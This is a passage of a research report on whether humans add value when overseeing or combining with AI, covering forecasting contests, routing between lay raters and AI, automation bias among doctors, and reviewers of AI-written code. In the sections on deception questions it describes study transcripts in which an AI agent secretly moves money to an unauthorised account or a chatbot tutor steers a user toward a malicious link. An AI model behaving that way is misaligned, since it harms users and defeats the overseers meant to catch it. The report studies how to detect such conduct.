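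### Did amateurs beat analysts with secret information?

Much of the project's fame comes from a claim that David Ignatius reported in the Washington Post in 2013, that its best forecasters had done about 30% better than the average for intelligence analysts who could read intercepts and other secret material. If the comparison were fair, it would be strong evidence that procedure can outweigh both expertise and access to secret information.

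The analysts made their forecasts on the intelligence community's internal prediction market, where people trade contracts on an event and the price serves as the group's probability. Goldstein, Hartman and colleagues (2015) found that the Good Judgment Project's best statistical combination of forecasts was more accurate than that market. In *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022), Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin objected that this comparison didn't separate the effect of who made the forecasts from the effect of how they were combined. The analysts' market appears to have had little trading, which makes prices less accurate. When the project's volunteers used a prediction market of their own, they did only about as well as the analysts.

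The project could also choose its best forecasters from thousands of volunteers by their record, and it trained them and put them in teams, while the analysts did not get the same treatment. It is also unclear how much secret information helped on these questions. An intercept might reveal a planned missile test, but it would probably add little to newspaper coverage on one of the project's questions, whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before January 2012.

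The 30% figure is therefore poor evidence that the amateurs were better judges of world affairs. The closer match between the two markets is more informative. It suggests that amateurs with public sources could forecast about as well as professionals with classified ones. Analysts may also have had little chance to learn from their mistakes. Mellers and colleagues cite an experiment in which the wording of a risky choice swayed intelligence analysts more than it swayed students, and suggest that the analysts had picked up bad habits in a job with poor feedback.

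### Where subject knowledge counted

In a later tournament, held in 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies forecasting methods, asked 169 superforecasters and subject specialists to forecast threats to humanity such as pandemics, nuclear war and AI. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored them on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. It found the two groups about equally accurate overall, so general forecasting skill had made up for the superforecasters' lack of subject expertise.

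Specialists predicted the speed of AI progress more accurately than superforecasters did. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July. AI experts also underestimated progress, but by less. The leaders of AI companies were the only group to overestimate it noticeably, and only slightly.

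Superforecasters' method may explain part of this. They start from past rates of change, which works well when those rates hold, but AI progress sped up in 2024. Todd says that when he made his own forecasts in early 2025, he could not tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often chose a point halfway between the old trend and the new one. He predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September. People who work on AI may have had better reasons to expect the faster trend to continue, and company leaders could also see models that the public could not.

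These questions provide less evidence than the same number of independent questions would. Benchmark scores, revenue and the length of tasks that AI can complete all rise when AI progress is fast, so forecasters' errors on these questions are correlated, as judges' errors can be. Anyone inclined to expect fast progress would have done well on most of them. People with that inclination may also be more likely to go into AI, in which case the experts would have looked worse than the superforecasters if progress had been slow.

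Expertise did not guarantee good forecasts either. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 published AI researchers. Their median estimate was that AI would first solve a mathematics problem of the Millennium Prize kind in about 2054, but Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

### Forecasters with AI assistants

Language models can give forecasters both knowledge and method. In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), Schoenegger, Park and colleagues asked 991 people to forecast six events with an AI assistant. One group used GPT-4-Turbo with instructions to reason like a superforecaster, and another used the same model with instructions to be overconfident and ignore base rates. The control group used a weaker model that gave no numerical forecasts. Both GPT-4-Turbo groups were 24% to 28% more accurate than the control group.

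The badly instructed assistant helped a surprising amount. The good assistant pulled ahead when the researchers left out one unusual question, with a gain of 41% against 29%, but they had not planned that analysis in advance. Most of the benefit seems to have come from access to a capable model and its numbers, and only some from the forecasting method in the instructions. The main comparison was also with people who had a weaker assistant, not with GPT-4-Turbo on its own, so it doesn't show complementarity.

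GPT-4-Turbo is now far behind the best models, and the newer evidence on AI assistance comes mostly from practice. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) writes that top forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their own analysis. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, now thinks the open question is how much human supervision AI forecasters still need.

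### AI forecasters against the best humans

A year ago the humans were ahead. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, reported in October 2025 on ForecastBench, a benchmark that the Forecasting Research Institute runs. The best model, GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101, while superforecasters scored 0.081. (ForecastBench counts only one of the two squares in the formula above, so its scores are half as large.)

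By July 2026, superforecasters had lost their lead over AI systems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found several systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, collects forecasts from several models, and has another model weigh their reasoning. Much of this resembles how Good Judgment teams worked.

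Good Judgment disputed the comparison in *Not So Fast*, pointing out that the human scores come from a single round in 2024, in which superforecasters worked largely alone and seldom updated their forecasts. The project's own experiments had shown that teamwork improves accuracy, so the benchmark tested superforecasters without an important part of their method. The company has a commercial interest in the comparison, but its criticism is fair, and the institute warns that its extrapolation from 2024 grows less reliable with time.

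Good Judgment also suspected the AI systems of copying market prices. Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters see the market's price. GPT-4.5's forecasts had followed those prices almost exactly (correlation 0.994). Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, found that none of the benchmark's 527 forecasters, including the superforecasters, had clearly beaten the price they were shown. On these questions, a tie between people and AI may mean little more than that both stayed close to the market.

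More recent human scores come from Metaculus, a forecasting platform that regularly sets a team of its best forecasters (the "Pros") against a team of the best AI forecasting systems (the "bots") on the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the bot team trailed by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in spring 2026, and by 0.26 in summer 2026. The last gap is far too small to distinguish from a tie. Individually, four of the ten Pros still beat every bot.

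This contest also bears on whether people add anything to an AI. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's own analyses and about 80 outside sources, notes that the Pros use language models too. The summer result therefore shows no clear difference between some of the world's best forecasters, free to use AI, and AI systems working without them. Ten proven forecasters added little that could be measured, so a company has little reason to expect more from an untrained employee with a chatbot.

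In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) concludes that AI now equals or beats the best humans on traditional forecasting questions. He says conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash, remain a challenge. De Neufville still considers AI's judgment generally worse than people's but thinks its speed makes up for this. For one question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from the Ethiopian election board's documents. A human forecaster who couldn't read Amharic would probably have had to make a rough guess, as would most experts on African politics.

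Method and ability also both matter among the AI forecasters. In Metaculus's early tournaments, the choice of model made the most difference, and no prompt could make a weaker model as good as the best ones. Once nearly everyone was using a leading model, differences in procedure began to determine who won. In autumn 2025, the top five bots scored 5 to 11 points per question higher than the same models did without the bots' added steps for searching, checking and averaging. *AI forecasting in 2026* estimates that a good procedure is worth about nine months of progress in the underlying models. Using more bots did not make up for lower quality. In summer 2026, the ten best bots together nearly tied with the Pros, but a team of all 274 bots trailed the Pros by 12 points.

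## Can combining lay raters with an AI beat the AI alone?

A company that needs thousands of AI outputs checked is more likely to hire lay raters through an online platform such as Prolific than to hire champion forecasters. Lay raters have no special knowledge of the task, and on many tasks they are now less accurate than the AI they are checking. Combining their judgments with the AI's can still be more accurate than using the AI alone if the raters are right on some of the questions the AI gets wrong and the company can tell which questions those are.

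### What perfect routing could gain

Routing means choosing, item by item, whether to use the human's answer or the AI's. Two quantities limit what it can achieve. Opportunity, written Ω, is the share of items on which the human is right and the AI wrong. Risk, written R, is the share on which the human is wrong and the AI right. If B is the share on which both are right, then

human accuracy = B + Ω

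AI accuracy = B + R

accuracy with perfect routing = B + Ω + R

A perfect router picks a right answer whenever either source has one. Subtracting the higher of the two accuracies from the last line leaves whichever of Ω and R is smaller:

gain over the better source = min(Ω, R)

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* reports the accuracy of an AI and of committees of lay raters on 3,957 questions, such as whether a household robot should refuse an instruction or whether an AI's message is deceptive. Three lay raters answered each question, and the researchers took the most common answer as the committee's verdict. The AI, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was right on 65.3% of the questions and the committees on 62.5%.

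| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Committee right | 49.8% | 12.7% (opportunity) |
| Committee wrong | 15.5% (risk) | 22.0% |

Perfect routing would score 49.8 + 12.7 + 15.5 = 78.0%, which is 12.7 points better than the AI alone. That figure can't be generalized to everyday AI work, because the researchers kept only tasks on which an AI had scored below 70% in screening. The gain from perfect routing can never exceed the AI's error rate, so it has to shrink as the AI improves.

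Opportunity also depends on how often the two sources err on the same questions. If the committees' errors had been independent of Sonnet's, they would have been right on 62.5% of the questions it missed, and opportunity would have been 21.7%. They were right on only 36.7% of them, because questions that are hard for an AI tend to be hard for people too. Even so, the committees could have improved on Sonnet's accuracy more than another AI could. On the test questions, perfect routing between Sonnet and the committees would have scored 79.1%, compared with 74.9% for Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash.

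A real router has to guess which source is right. If it sends a share s of the opportunity items and a share f of the risk items to the committee, its gain over Sonnet in percentage points is

12.7s − 15.5f

Tossing a coin for every question makes s and f both one half and loses 1.4 points. A router that found half of the opportunity items and wrongly overrode a fifth of the risk items would gain just over three points. Risk always exceeds opportunity by the AI's lead in accuracy, so the further ahead the AI is, the more selective the router has to be.

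### The record of human-AI teams

Experiments have rarely come close to these ceilings. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64, where g is the gap between two averages in standard deviations), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23).

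The result depended heavily on which partner was stronger. The combination beat both partners when people were more accurate than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate (g = −0.54). One research team had used the same interface, the same pool of participants and equally accurate AIs on several tasks. When classifying pictures of birds, people scored 81% alone, the AI scored 73%, and people with the AI's advice scored 90%. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone, the AI scored 73%, and people with its advice scored 69%.

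In more than 95% of the systems, the human made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust advice about it. This plausibly explains the results for birds and hotel reviews, but it is still a hypothesis. If it is right, it is a problem for oversight, where the AI is increasingly better at the task than the human. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer, the two remedies researchers had studied most, made no detectable difference on average.

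Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI, such as image classifiers. In October 2026 the same team published *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), an update on generative AI that used AI agents to find the papers and extract the results. It covers 420 papers and shows much the same pattern. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because the rest didn't test the AI alone.

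The update also found that results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, and that AI helped crowdworkers less than other participants. These are correlations across very different studies, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat them as ideas to test.

### Evidence instead of a verdict

The clearest success for lay raters comes from fact-checking. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, used 1,918 sentences that Gemini had written for users in late 2023 and early 2024. Trained fact-checkers supplied the correct labels. The AI under test, a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, took the most common verdict, and measured the AI's confidence as the share of valid runs that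 gave that verdict.

Combining lay raters with the AI raised accuracy to 89.3%, from 87.7% for the AI alone. Majority votes of lay raters alone were right on 80.6% of the sentences. The combined system used the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and the raters' verdict otherwise. The raters decided 280 sentences, about 15% of the total, and got 71.3% of them right, compared with 60.5% for the AI. That 10.8-point advantage added 1.6 points to overall accuracy.

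Next, the researchers tried to improve people's accuracy on the sentences the AI was unsure about. One group worked alone, and nine others saw different parts of the fact-checker's output. The only help that significantly raised accuracy was showing raters the search results and selected quotations without the AI's reasoning or verdict. Individual raters who saw this evidence scored 73.3%, compared with 67.3% for those who worked alone.

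Splitting the sentences by whether the AI's verdict was correct shows why. When the AI was right, evidence raised raters' accuracy from 71% to 79%. When it was wrong, they scored 64% with the evidence and about 61% without it. Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict reached 86% when the AI was right, but did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. Doubling raters' hourly pay if they were accurate enough did not eliminate this over-reliance. An AI that reaches the wrong verdict may still have found the right web pages, and a rater who sees only those pages can reach a different verdict.

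With majority votes from raters who saw evidence, routing scored 91.3%, two points higher than with unaided ratings. The evidence probably accounts for less of that gain than the comparison suggests, because the unaided ratings came from the first round, when raters had less practice, while Jain and colleagues opened the evidence round to everyone who had taken part before. When they later ran both conditions at the same time with practised raters, routing scored 90.3% without help and 90.5% with evidence. Showing these raters everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence, now lowered their accuracy on the uncertain sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

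Unaided raters had improved from 67.3% to 74.1% on those sentences between the two rounds, slightly more than the earlier group had improved when given evidence. They had gained procedural skill at fact-checking rather than expertise in the sentences' many subjects, although weaker raters may also have dropped out. The gain from routing looks more reliable than the gain from evidence. The researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they scored, which inflates the result, but the threshold worked again with the later ratings.

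### When confidence does not reveal the errors

Routing worked in fact-checking because the AI's confidence fell when it was likely to be wrong, and people's accuracy fell less. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tried similar methods on a wider range of work in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. Their 1,886 questions came from nine sources and covered graduate-level science, long stories, web research and transcripts of AIs that might be deceiving someone. They left one source out of the routing tests because the AI, GPT-5-mini, got 98% of its questions right.

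On the remaining 952 test questions, GPT-5-mini was right on 68.9% and the majority vote of lay raters was right on 49.9%. The best routing rules scored 69.3%. That 0.4-point gain is about four questions, and the study had almost no chance of distinguishing an effect that small from luck.

Switching from the AI's answer to the human answer would have helped on 8.9% of the questions (the opportunity), so perfect routing would have scored about 78%. But because the AI was 19 points more accurate than the humans, switching would have hurt on about 28% (the risk), roughly three times as many. The routing rules therefore kept the AI's answer on at least 93% of the questions.

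To do better, a router needs a signal that separates the AI's wrong answers from its right ones. Researchers measure how well a signal does this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A perfect signal scores 1 and a useless one 0.5. On the deception transcripts, Xu and colleagues tried 39 ways of calculating GPT-5-mini's confidence, and all scored about 0.5. The worst case was SHADE-Arena, a set of transcripts in which an AI agent may be doing harmful work alongside its assigned task. GPT-5-mini was wrong about 40% of the time there, yet its confidence stayed high.

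Better calibration would not have solved the problem. A model that assigns 70% confidence to every answer is perfectly calibrated if 70% of its answers are right, but the scores don't distinguish the right answers from the wrong ones.

The confidence scores in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* were more informative, with an AUROC of 0.73 for Sonnet and 0.68 for Gemini, but routing still achieved little. The researchers tested 260 set-ups, each combining a set of questions, a confidence measure, a calibration method and a pairing of humans with an AI. On average, the set-ups scored 0.3 points below the humans or the AI alone, whichever did better, even though the researchers used the routing rule that did best on the test questions for each set-up.

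This average slightly understates how well routing works. It gives a set of 58 questions as much weight as one of 1,227, and it compares routing with the better source for each set, though a company might not know in advance which source is better. Across all 3,163 test questions combined, simple routing between Sonnet and unaided committees scored about 68%, one percentage point more than Sonnet alone. Perfect routing would have added 12 points.

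A router that relies on the AI's confidence can miss cases where the committee would have corrected it. On instructions that a household robot should have refused, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer on all five attempts in 39 cases where the committee was right. A rule that keeps the AI's answer when it is consistent gets all 39 wrong. Another rule, fitted to Gemini's confidence, chose the AI's answer every time, including on all 418 questions where the committee could have corrected it.

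Routing by subject matter might avoid this, since people and AI seem to notice different things. Xu and colleagues found that people caught a chatbot steering its user into giving away a researcher's email address, while GPT-5-mini caught disguised links. The later researchers instructed a model to use patterns like these to choose who should answer each question. This routing did no better than the AI alone, so the patterns from one collection of tasks did not hold in another.

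Patterns that researchers find after the fact can also be less useful than they look. In one question set from the later study, each question lists several statements about a culture to mark as true or false. When Sonnet marked more than one statement as true and only one of Sonnet and the committee had the correct answer, the committee was right in 96 of 119 cases. When Sonnet marked exactly one as true, Sonnet was right in 133 of 153 such cases. Sending people the questions where Sonnet marked more than one statement as true would have added 73 correct answers out of 1,227. But 93% of the questions in the set have exactly one true statement, and telling Sonnet this might have brought much of the same gain without any raters.

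### When help spreads the AI's mistakes

Showing people the AI's work before they answer can improve their scores but make them less useful as a check on the AI. Xu and colleagues tested this on 122 questions for which GPT-5-mini had especially low confidence. They showed raters the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. The raters' individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%.

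About two thirds of the additional correct answers came on questions the AI had answered correctly, where raters' accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9%. On questions the AI had answered incorrectly, their accuracy rose from 19.3% to 24.6%, which could easily be chance. When the AI's answer was wrong, raters still took one of its suggestions 61% of the time. They had mostly learned to repeat correct answers that the company would already have had from the AI.

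*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* found that committees of raters with AI help corrected fewer of the AI's errors than unaided committees did. One group saw three candidate answers from Sonnet, in random order and without its confidence, to discourage deference. On questions that Sonnet got wrong when working alone, their committees were right 20.6% of the time, compared with 36.7% for unaided committees. Another group worked through subtasks prepared by Gemini. On questions that Gemini got wrong, their committees were right 21.8% of the time, compared with 36.2% for unaided committees. Both groups did better than unaided committees on questions the AI got right.

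Committees using Gemini's subtasks scored 64.5% overall, two points more than unaided committees. But opportunity, the share of all questions on which they could correct Gemini, fell from 13.2% to about 8%. The aided raters repeated more of Gemini's mistakes, which a company tracking only their accuracy would have missed.

In one question, a chatbot had told a user that they were statistically less likely to develop an eating disorder, which assumed the user was male. When then asked about the user's gender, the chatbot replied that it had no information. All three unaided raters correctly called the reply deceptive. The three raters with help saw one candidate answer that called the reply truthful and another that pointed out the earlier assumption, and two of them chose the first. Such mistakes were common on questions about deception, where raters who picked from the list chose correctly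 only 11% of the time when Sonnet's top answer was wrong but the right one was listed.

The researchers could not confirm that they had assigned raters to conditions at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The assistants also could not search the web, although the AIs they stood in for could on two of the eight sets. On one of those two, Sonnet's candidate answers cut committee accuracy by 26 points, probably in part because the advice was worse than Sonnet's normal answer. These problems make the size of the drop uncertain. Its direction is more believable because Jain and colleagues also found a drop in fact-checking, with separate groups of raters and an assistant that could search. GPT-5-mini's suggestions may have lowered accuracy less only because raters had little accuracy to lose, since without help they were right on fewer than one in five of the questions it missed.

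Neither of the 2026 studies showed raters evidence without an answer, the kind of help that had worked best in fact-checking. Their results count against giving raters lists of suggested answers or pre-filled subtasks, but don't show whether evidence alone would help on these harder tasks.

### Why breaking up the task helped only sometimes

If AI answers mislead raters, a company could instead ask people only for what the AI is missing. Xu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini break each question into subtasks, about nine on average, and give each an answer and a confidence score. Raters had to answer the subtasks that scored below 0.8 and could correct the rest. GPT-5-mini then combined the results into a final answer. The table gives the results for the 122 uncertain questions, using majority votes for the unaided raters.

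| Type of question | Number | Raters alone | AI alone | With subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web research | 20 | 45% | 30% | 55% |
| Long stories | 16 | 38% | 63% | 63% |
| Very hard academic questions | 11 | 0% | 0% | 18% |
| Logic and language puzzles | 46 | 28% | 26% | 26% |
| Graduate-level science | 12 | 50% | 33% | 8% |
| Deception | 17 | 53% | 82% | 0% |

The groups are small, and the 18% is two questions, but the differences make sense given what the raters had to do. Many of the web research questions require several linked facts, such as finding a politician who took up a post in the year of two other events. A person can look up each fact separately, and GPT-5-mini passed almost half of these subtasks to people. Dividing the work this way beat both people and the AI working alone.

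On the stories, GPT-5-mini sent people only 0.5% of the subtasks, and the final score was the same as GPT-5-mini's alone. People appear to have improved from 38% to 63%, but they contributed almost nothing to the answers.

The deception questions failed because the subtasks did not cover deception. In one transcript, a chatbot acting as a tutor tried to get its user to click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. GPT-5-mini produced ten subtasks about weeds, ground cover and keeping cats away, but none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. In another, an agent secretly moved money to an unauthorised account, and the 14 subtasks dealt with spreadsheet columns and payment checks. GPT-5-mini answered all of them confidently and sent none to a person. Guessing yes or no at random would have got about half of the deception questions right.

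A fact-finding question can be divided without losing its meaning, because each part is a smaller factual question. Deception often lies in how the parts of a conversation relate, as when a harmless chat about gardening keeps returning to one link. Someone who sees only the separate parts has no reason to look for that pattern. Xu and colleagues propose asking about behaviour in each part, for example whether it fits the assistant's stated goal, or showing people the whole conversation with suspicious passages highlighted.

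The later study tried to fix part of the problem by having Gemini explain how each subtask related to the original question. On SHADE-Arena, committees with subtasks scored 71.7%, compared with about 61% for unaided committees, but Gemini alone also scored 71.7%. Losing the original question was no longer the problem, but copying still was. On the culture questions, where the researchers counted, Gemini had filled in 96% of the subtasks before the raters saw them.

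Because all of these raters were lay people, the studies by Jain, Xu and their colleagues, and the larger one that followed, compare protocols but don't test whether expertise matters. It might matter on the graduate-level science questions, many of which required a chemist to weigh several constraints at once. On these questions, using subtasks reduced the number of correct answers from six out of twelve to one. On some, GPT-5-mini answered every subtask confidently, sent none to a person and still got the final answer wrong. Xu and colleagues think recruiting experts would address this failure more directly than redesigning the subtasks.

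## What does an expert overseer add?

Replacing lay raters with experts will help only if the experts catch errors that lay raters miss, and still catch them after an AI has suggested a different answer. Medicine offers the closest tests, because researchers can show the same cases to doctors at several stages of training. The main danger they have studied is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer and give contrary evidence too little weight.

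### Radiologists given wrong advice

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested grade. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from an AI, but the review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) points out that the system was simulated. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

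| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Correct over all 40 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |
| Suggestions alone | 100% | 0% | 70% |

The last column is the average of the other two, weighted by the 28 right and 12 wrong suggestions. Veterans scored less than three points higher than beginners when the suggestion was right and about 26 points higher when it was wrong. A study in which the AI is nearly always right would therefore make veterans look barely better than beginners, even if they were much better at catching its rare mistakes. But when the suggestion was wrong, the veterans still answered incorrectly more than half the time, and overall they scored about the same as someone who accepted every suggestion.

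These rates also give a rough idea of how bad an AI would have to be before a radiologist improved on it. If the AI errs on a share e of images, a very experienced radiologist corrects 0.455e of the total but gets 0.177(1 − e) wrong that the AI had right. The corrections outnumber the new errors only when

0.455e > 0.177(1 − e), or e > 28%

The threshold for the inexperienced group is 51%. The calculation assumes that people would treat a more accurate AI the same way, but they would probably question it less. It also counts every wrong grade equally, even though some neighbouring grades lead to the same care.

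Nobody graded these mammograms without a suggestion, so the 12 misleading cases may have been harder. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) had nine readers examine brain scans with and without AI. When the AI falsely reported an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called the scan normal in 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without the AI. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. The result for very experienced readers depends on a handful of people, but *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) found a similar pattern among radiology residents. Wrong estimates reduced correct decisions about patients' care from 84% to 67%. Early-stage residents' diagnoses became less accurate, while those of advanced residents held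 steady.

Expertise seems to weaken automation bias without reliably removing it. One likely reason it helps is that experts can check a suggestion more easily. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026) reports that people defer to an algorithm more often as its output becomes harder to verify.

### Doctors using GPT-4, with and without a workflow

The radiology studies exposed doctors to deliberate errors. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) instead tested doctors with GPT-4's real advice, which was usually good. In late 2023, the study randomly assigned 50 physicians to use their usual resources either with GPT-4 or alone. The physicians had an hour for up to six written cases based on real patients. For each case, they named three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, chose the most likely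 one, and proposed up to three next steps. Other physicians graded the answers without knowing who had written them.

The physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, but it had the advantage of a prompt the researchers had refined over several drafts, while the physicians used the chatbot as they pleased.

The results by seniority are close to the two-by-two comparison of expertise and protocol, but with access to an AI in place of protocol. Attendings, who have finished their training, had a median score of 79% with GPT-4 and 75% without it. Residents, who are still in training, had medians of 76% and 74%. The trial was too small to establish any of these differences, and all four medians were at least 13 points below GPT-4 alone. The trial also did not compare experts with novices, as this report uses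 those terms, because even the residents were qualified doctors.

Goh and colleagues suggested either training doctors to write better prompts or building fixed prompts into their software. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tested something like the second option on 70 clinicians, using the same cases and scoring. They gave a version of GPT-4 standing instructions to diagnose each case itself, compare its diagnosis with the clinician's, list where the two agreed and disagreed, and criticise both. Clinicians had to paste in the whole case. One group of 27 saw the AI's diagnosis before giving their own. The other 43 answered alone, then revised their answers after seeing the AI's.

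Clinicians who saw the AI's answer before giving their own scored 85%. Those who answered first scored 75% on their own and 82% after seeing the AI's answer. The AI alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly different from the scores of the clinicians who used it. Years of experience made no significant difference either.

A structured workflow thus added 7 to 10 points, whereas free use had added 2. The protocol may not account for all of this difference, because nobody randomly assigned clinicians to structured or free use of the same AI. The trials took place a year apart, and 39% of the later participants already used generative AI every week, compared with 16% of the earlier ones. The pasting rule may also explain much of the gain, since it ensured that every clinician saw a complete AI answer to every case. Clinicians who had copied that answer would have scored about 87%. The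 workflow may therefore have helped mainly by getting clinicians to use good advice, and the results showed no sign of complementarity.

The AI was supposed to diagnose each case independently, but when clinicians answered first, it could see their answers. In a sample of these cases, Everett and colleagues found that the AI repeated all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time. When it hadn't seen a clinician's answer, its diagnoses included all three from a matched clinician only 3% of the time. Such copying makes the AI's second opinion a poor check on the clinician's, but asking for the AI's diagnosis before showing it the clinician's would probably fix this.

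Treatment decisions show a similar pattern. According to *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, GPT-4 significantly improved physicians' choices in an earlier trial, but physicians with the AI did no better than the AI alone. BMJ Digital Health & AI's *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) notes that such results contradict the "fundamental theorem" of medical informatics, that a person with a computer outperforms either alone. Kasparov made the same claim in his ranking of chess teams. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) raises the possibility that physician supervision sometimes makes the result less accurate.

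The good average scores depend on the AI's advice being good, so they don't show that doctors can safely rely on it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) tested the effect of flawed advice. The 44 participants, all physicians in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Half could consult unaltered ChatGPT-4o recommendations on six cases, and the other half could consult recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% chose to consult the AI.

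Physicians with sound advice scored 84.9%, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 points. Only half the cases contained errors, so the loss on those cases was probably closer to 28 points. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have given some protection, but these physicians were clearly still vulnerable.

### Experts and novices with the same agent

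The clinical trials compared doctors with other doctors. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) studied a more varied group of 20 designers, product managers, software engineers and data scientists at a large technology company. Each had 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a firm, using a coding agent that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The dataset did not record who had left, as the written brief stated, so participants had to construct a substitute for the missing label and consider what it could show.

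When the agent was given only the brief, it made an error called label leakage. For example, an agent might label everyone who works late and attends few meetings as likely to leave, then train a model to predict that label from working hours and meetings. The model will be very accurate, but only because it reproduces the agent's own definition. In the study, such models had reported accuracies of about 90% or more but gave no real evidence about who would resign.

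Ma and colleagues classed eight participants as experts and twelve as novices, based on self-reported experience and confidence in data science. They scored each notebook (the file containing the code and results) for completeness and validity, and asked participants about what they had built.

| | Experts | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Ran the full analysis and showed outputs | 2 of 8 | 6 of 12 |
| Validity of the notebook | 59% | 50% |
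| Understanding of the work | 51% | 22% |
| Models with label leakage | 4 of 6 | 7 of 9 |
| Noticed the leakage problem | 2 | 0 |

Experts more often explored the data and broke the problem into steps, and all four people who gave the agent critical guidance when reviewing its work were experts. Novices more often pasted in the brief and accepted what came back. One designer sent two prompts, the second asking the agent whether its work met all the requirements. The resulting notebook scored 100% for completeness, but the designer scored zero for understanding. A software engineer, also a novice, had agents criticise each other. In both cases, neither the agents nor the person overseeing them caught the leakage.

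Experts who delegated heavily also lost track of the work. Three of the eight scored zero for understanding, including one who divided the job among three subagents and ran out of time before reviewing the result. Participants who scrutinized the work more closely finished less of it. The seven who understood their work best had notebooks that were 30% complete on average, compared with 76% for the eleven who understood theirs least.

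With so few people, these differences are weak evidence. Both participants who noticed the leakage were experts, but if the two had been a random pair from the 20, both would have been experts about one time in seven. The gap in leaky models is even weaker evidence, because more than half the time chance alone would favour the experts by at least as much. Participants rated their own expertise, and the self-rated experts tended to trust AI more, so the effects of expertise and trust are hard to separate. All the results come from one company, one agent and one task, and participants had 30 minutes where the original hiring test had allowed several days. Ma and colleagues offer the results as hypotheses. Everyone checked the model ad hoc, so the study can't show how novices would have done with a good procedure.

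### Critics for skilled reviewers

OpenAI's work on CriticGPT is an early case of adding a procedure to existing expertise. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, recruited reviewers with a median of five years' Python experience from the pool of contractors who helped train ChatGPT. The reviewers spent about 50 minutes on each review and could run the code and consult manuals. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT still caught many more of the bugs planted by other contractors than the reviewers did.

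McAleese and colleagues thought the main reason was that people made fewer comments. They also found that reviewers, despite five years of programming, sometimes lacked the necessary domain knowledge, such as familiarity with a particular Python library.

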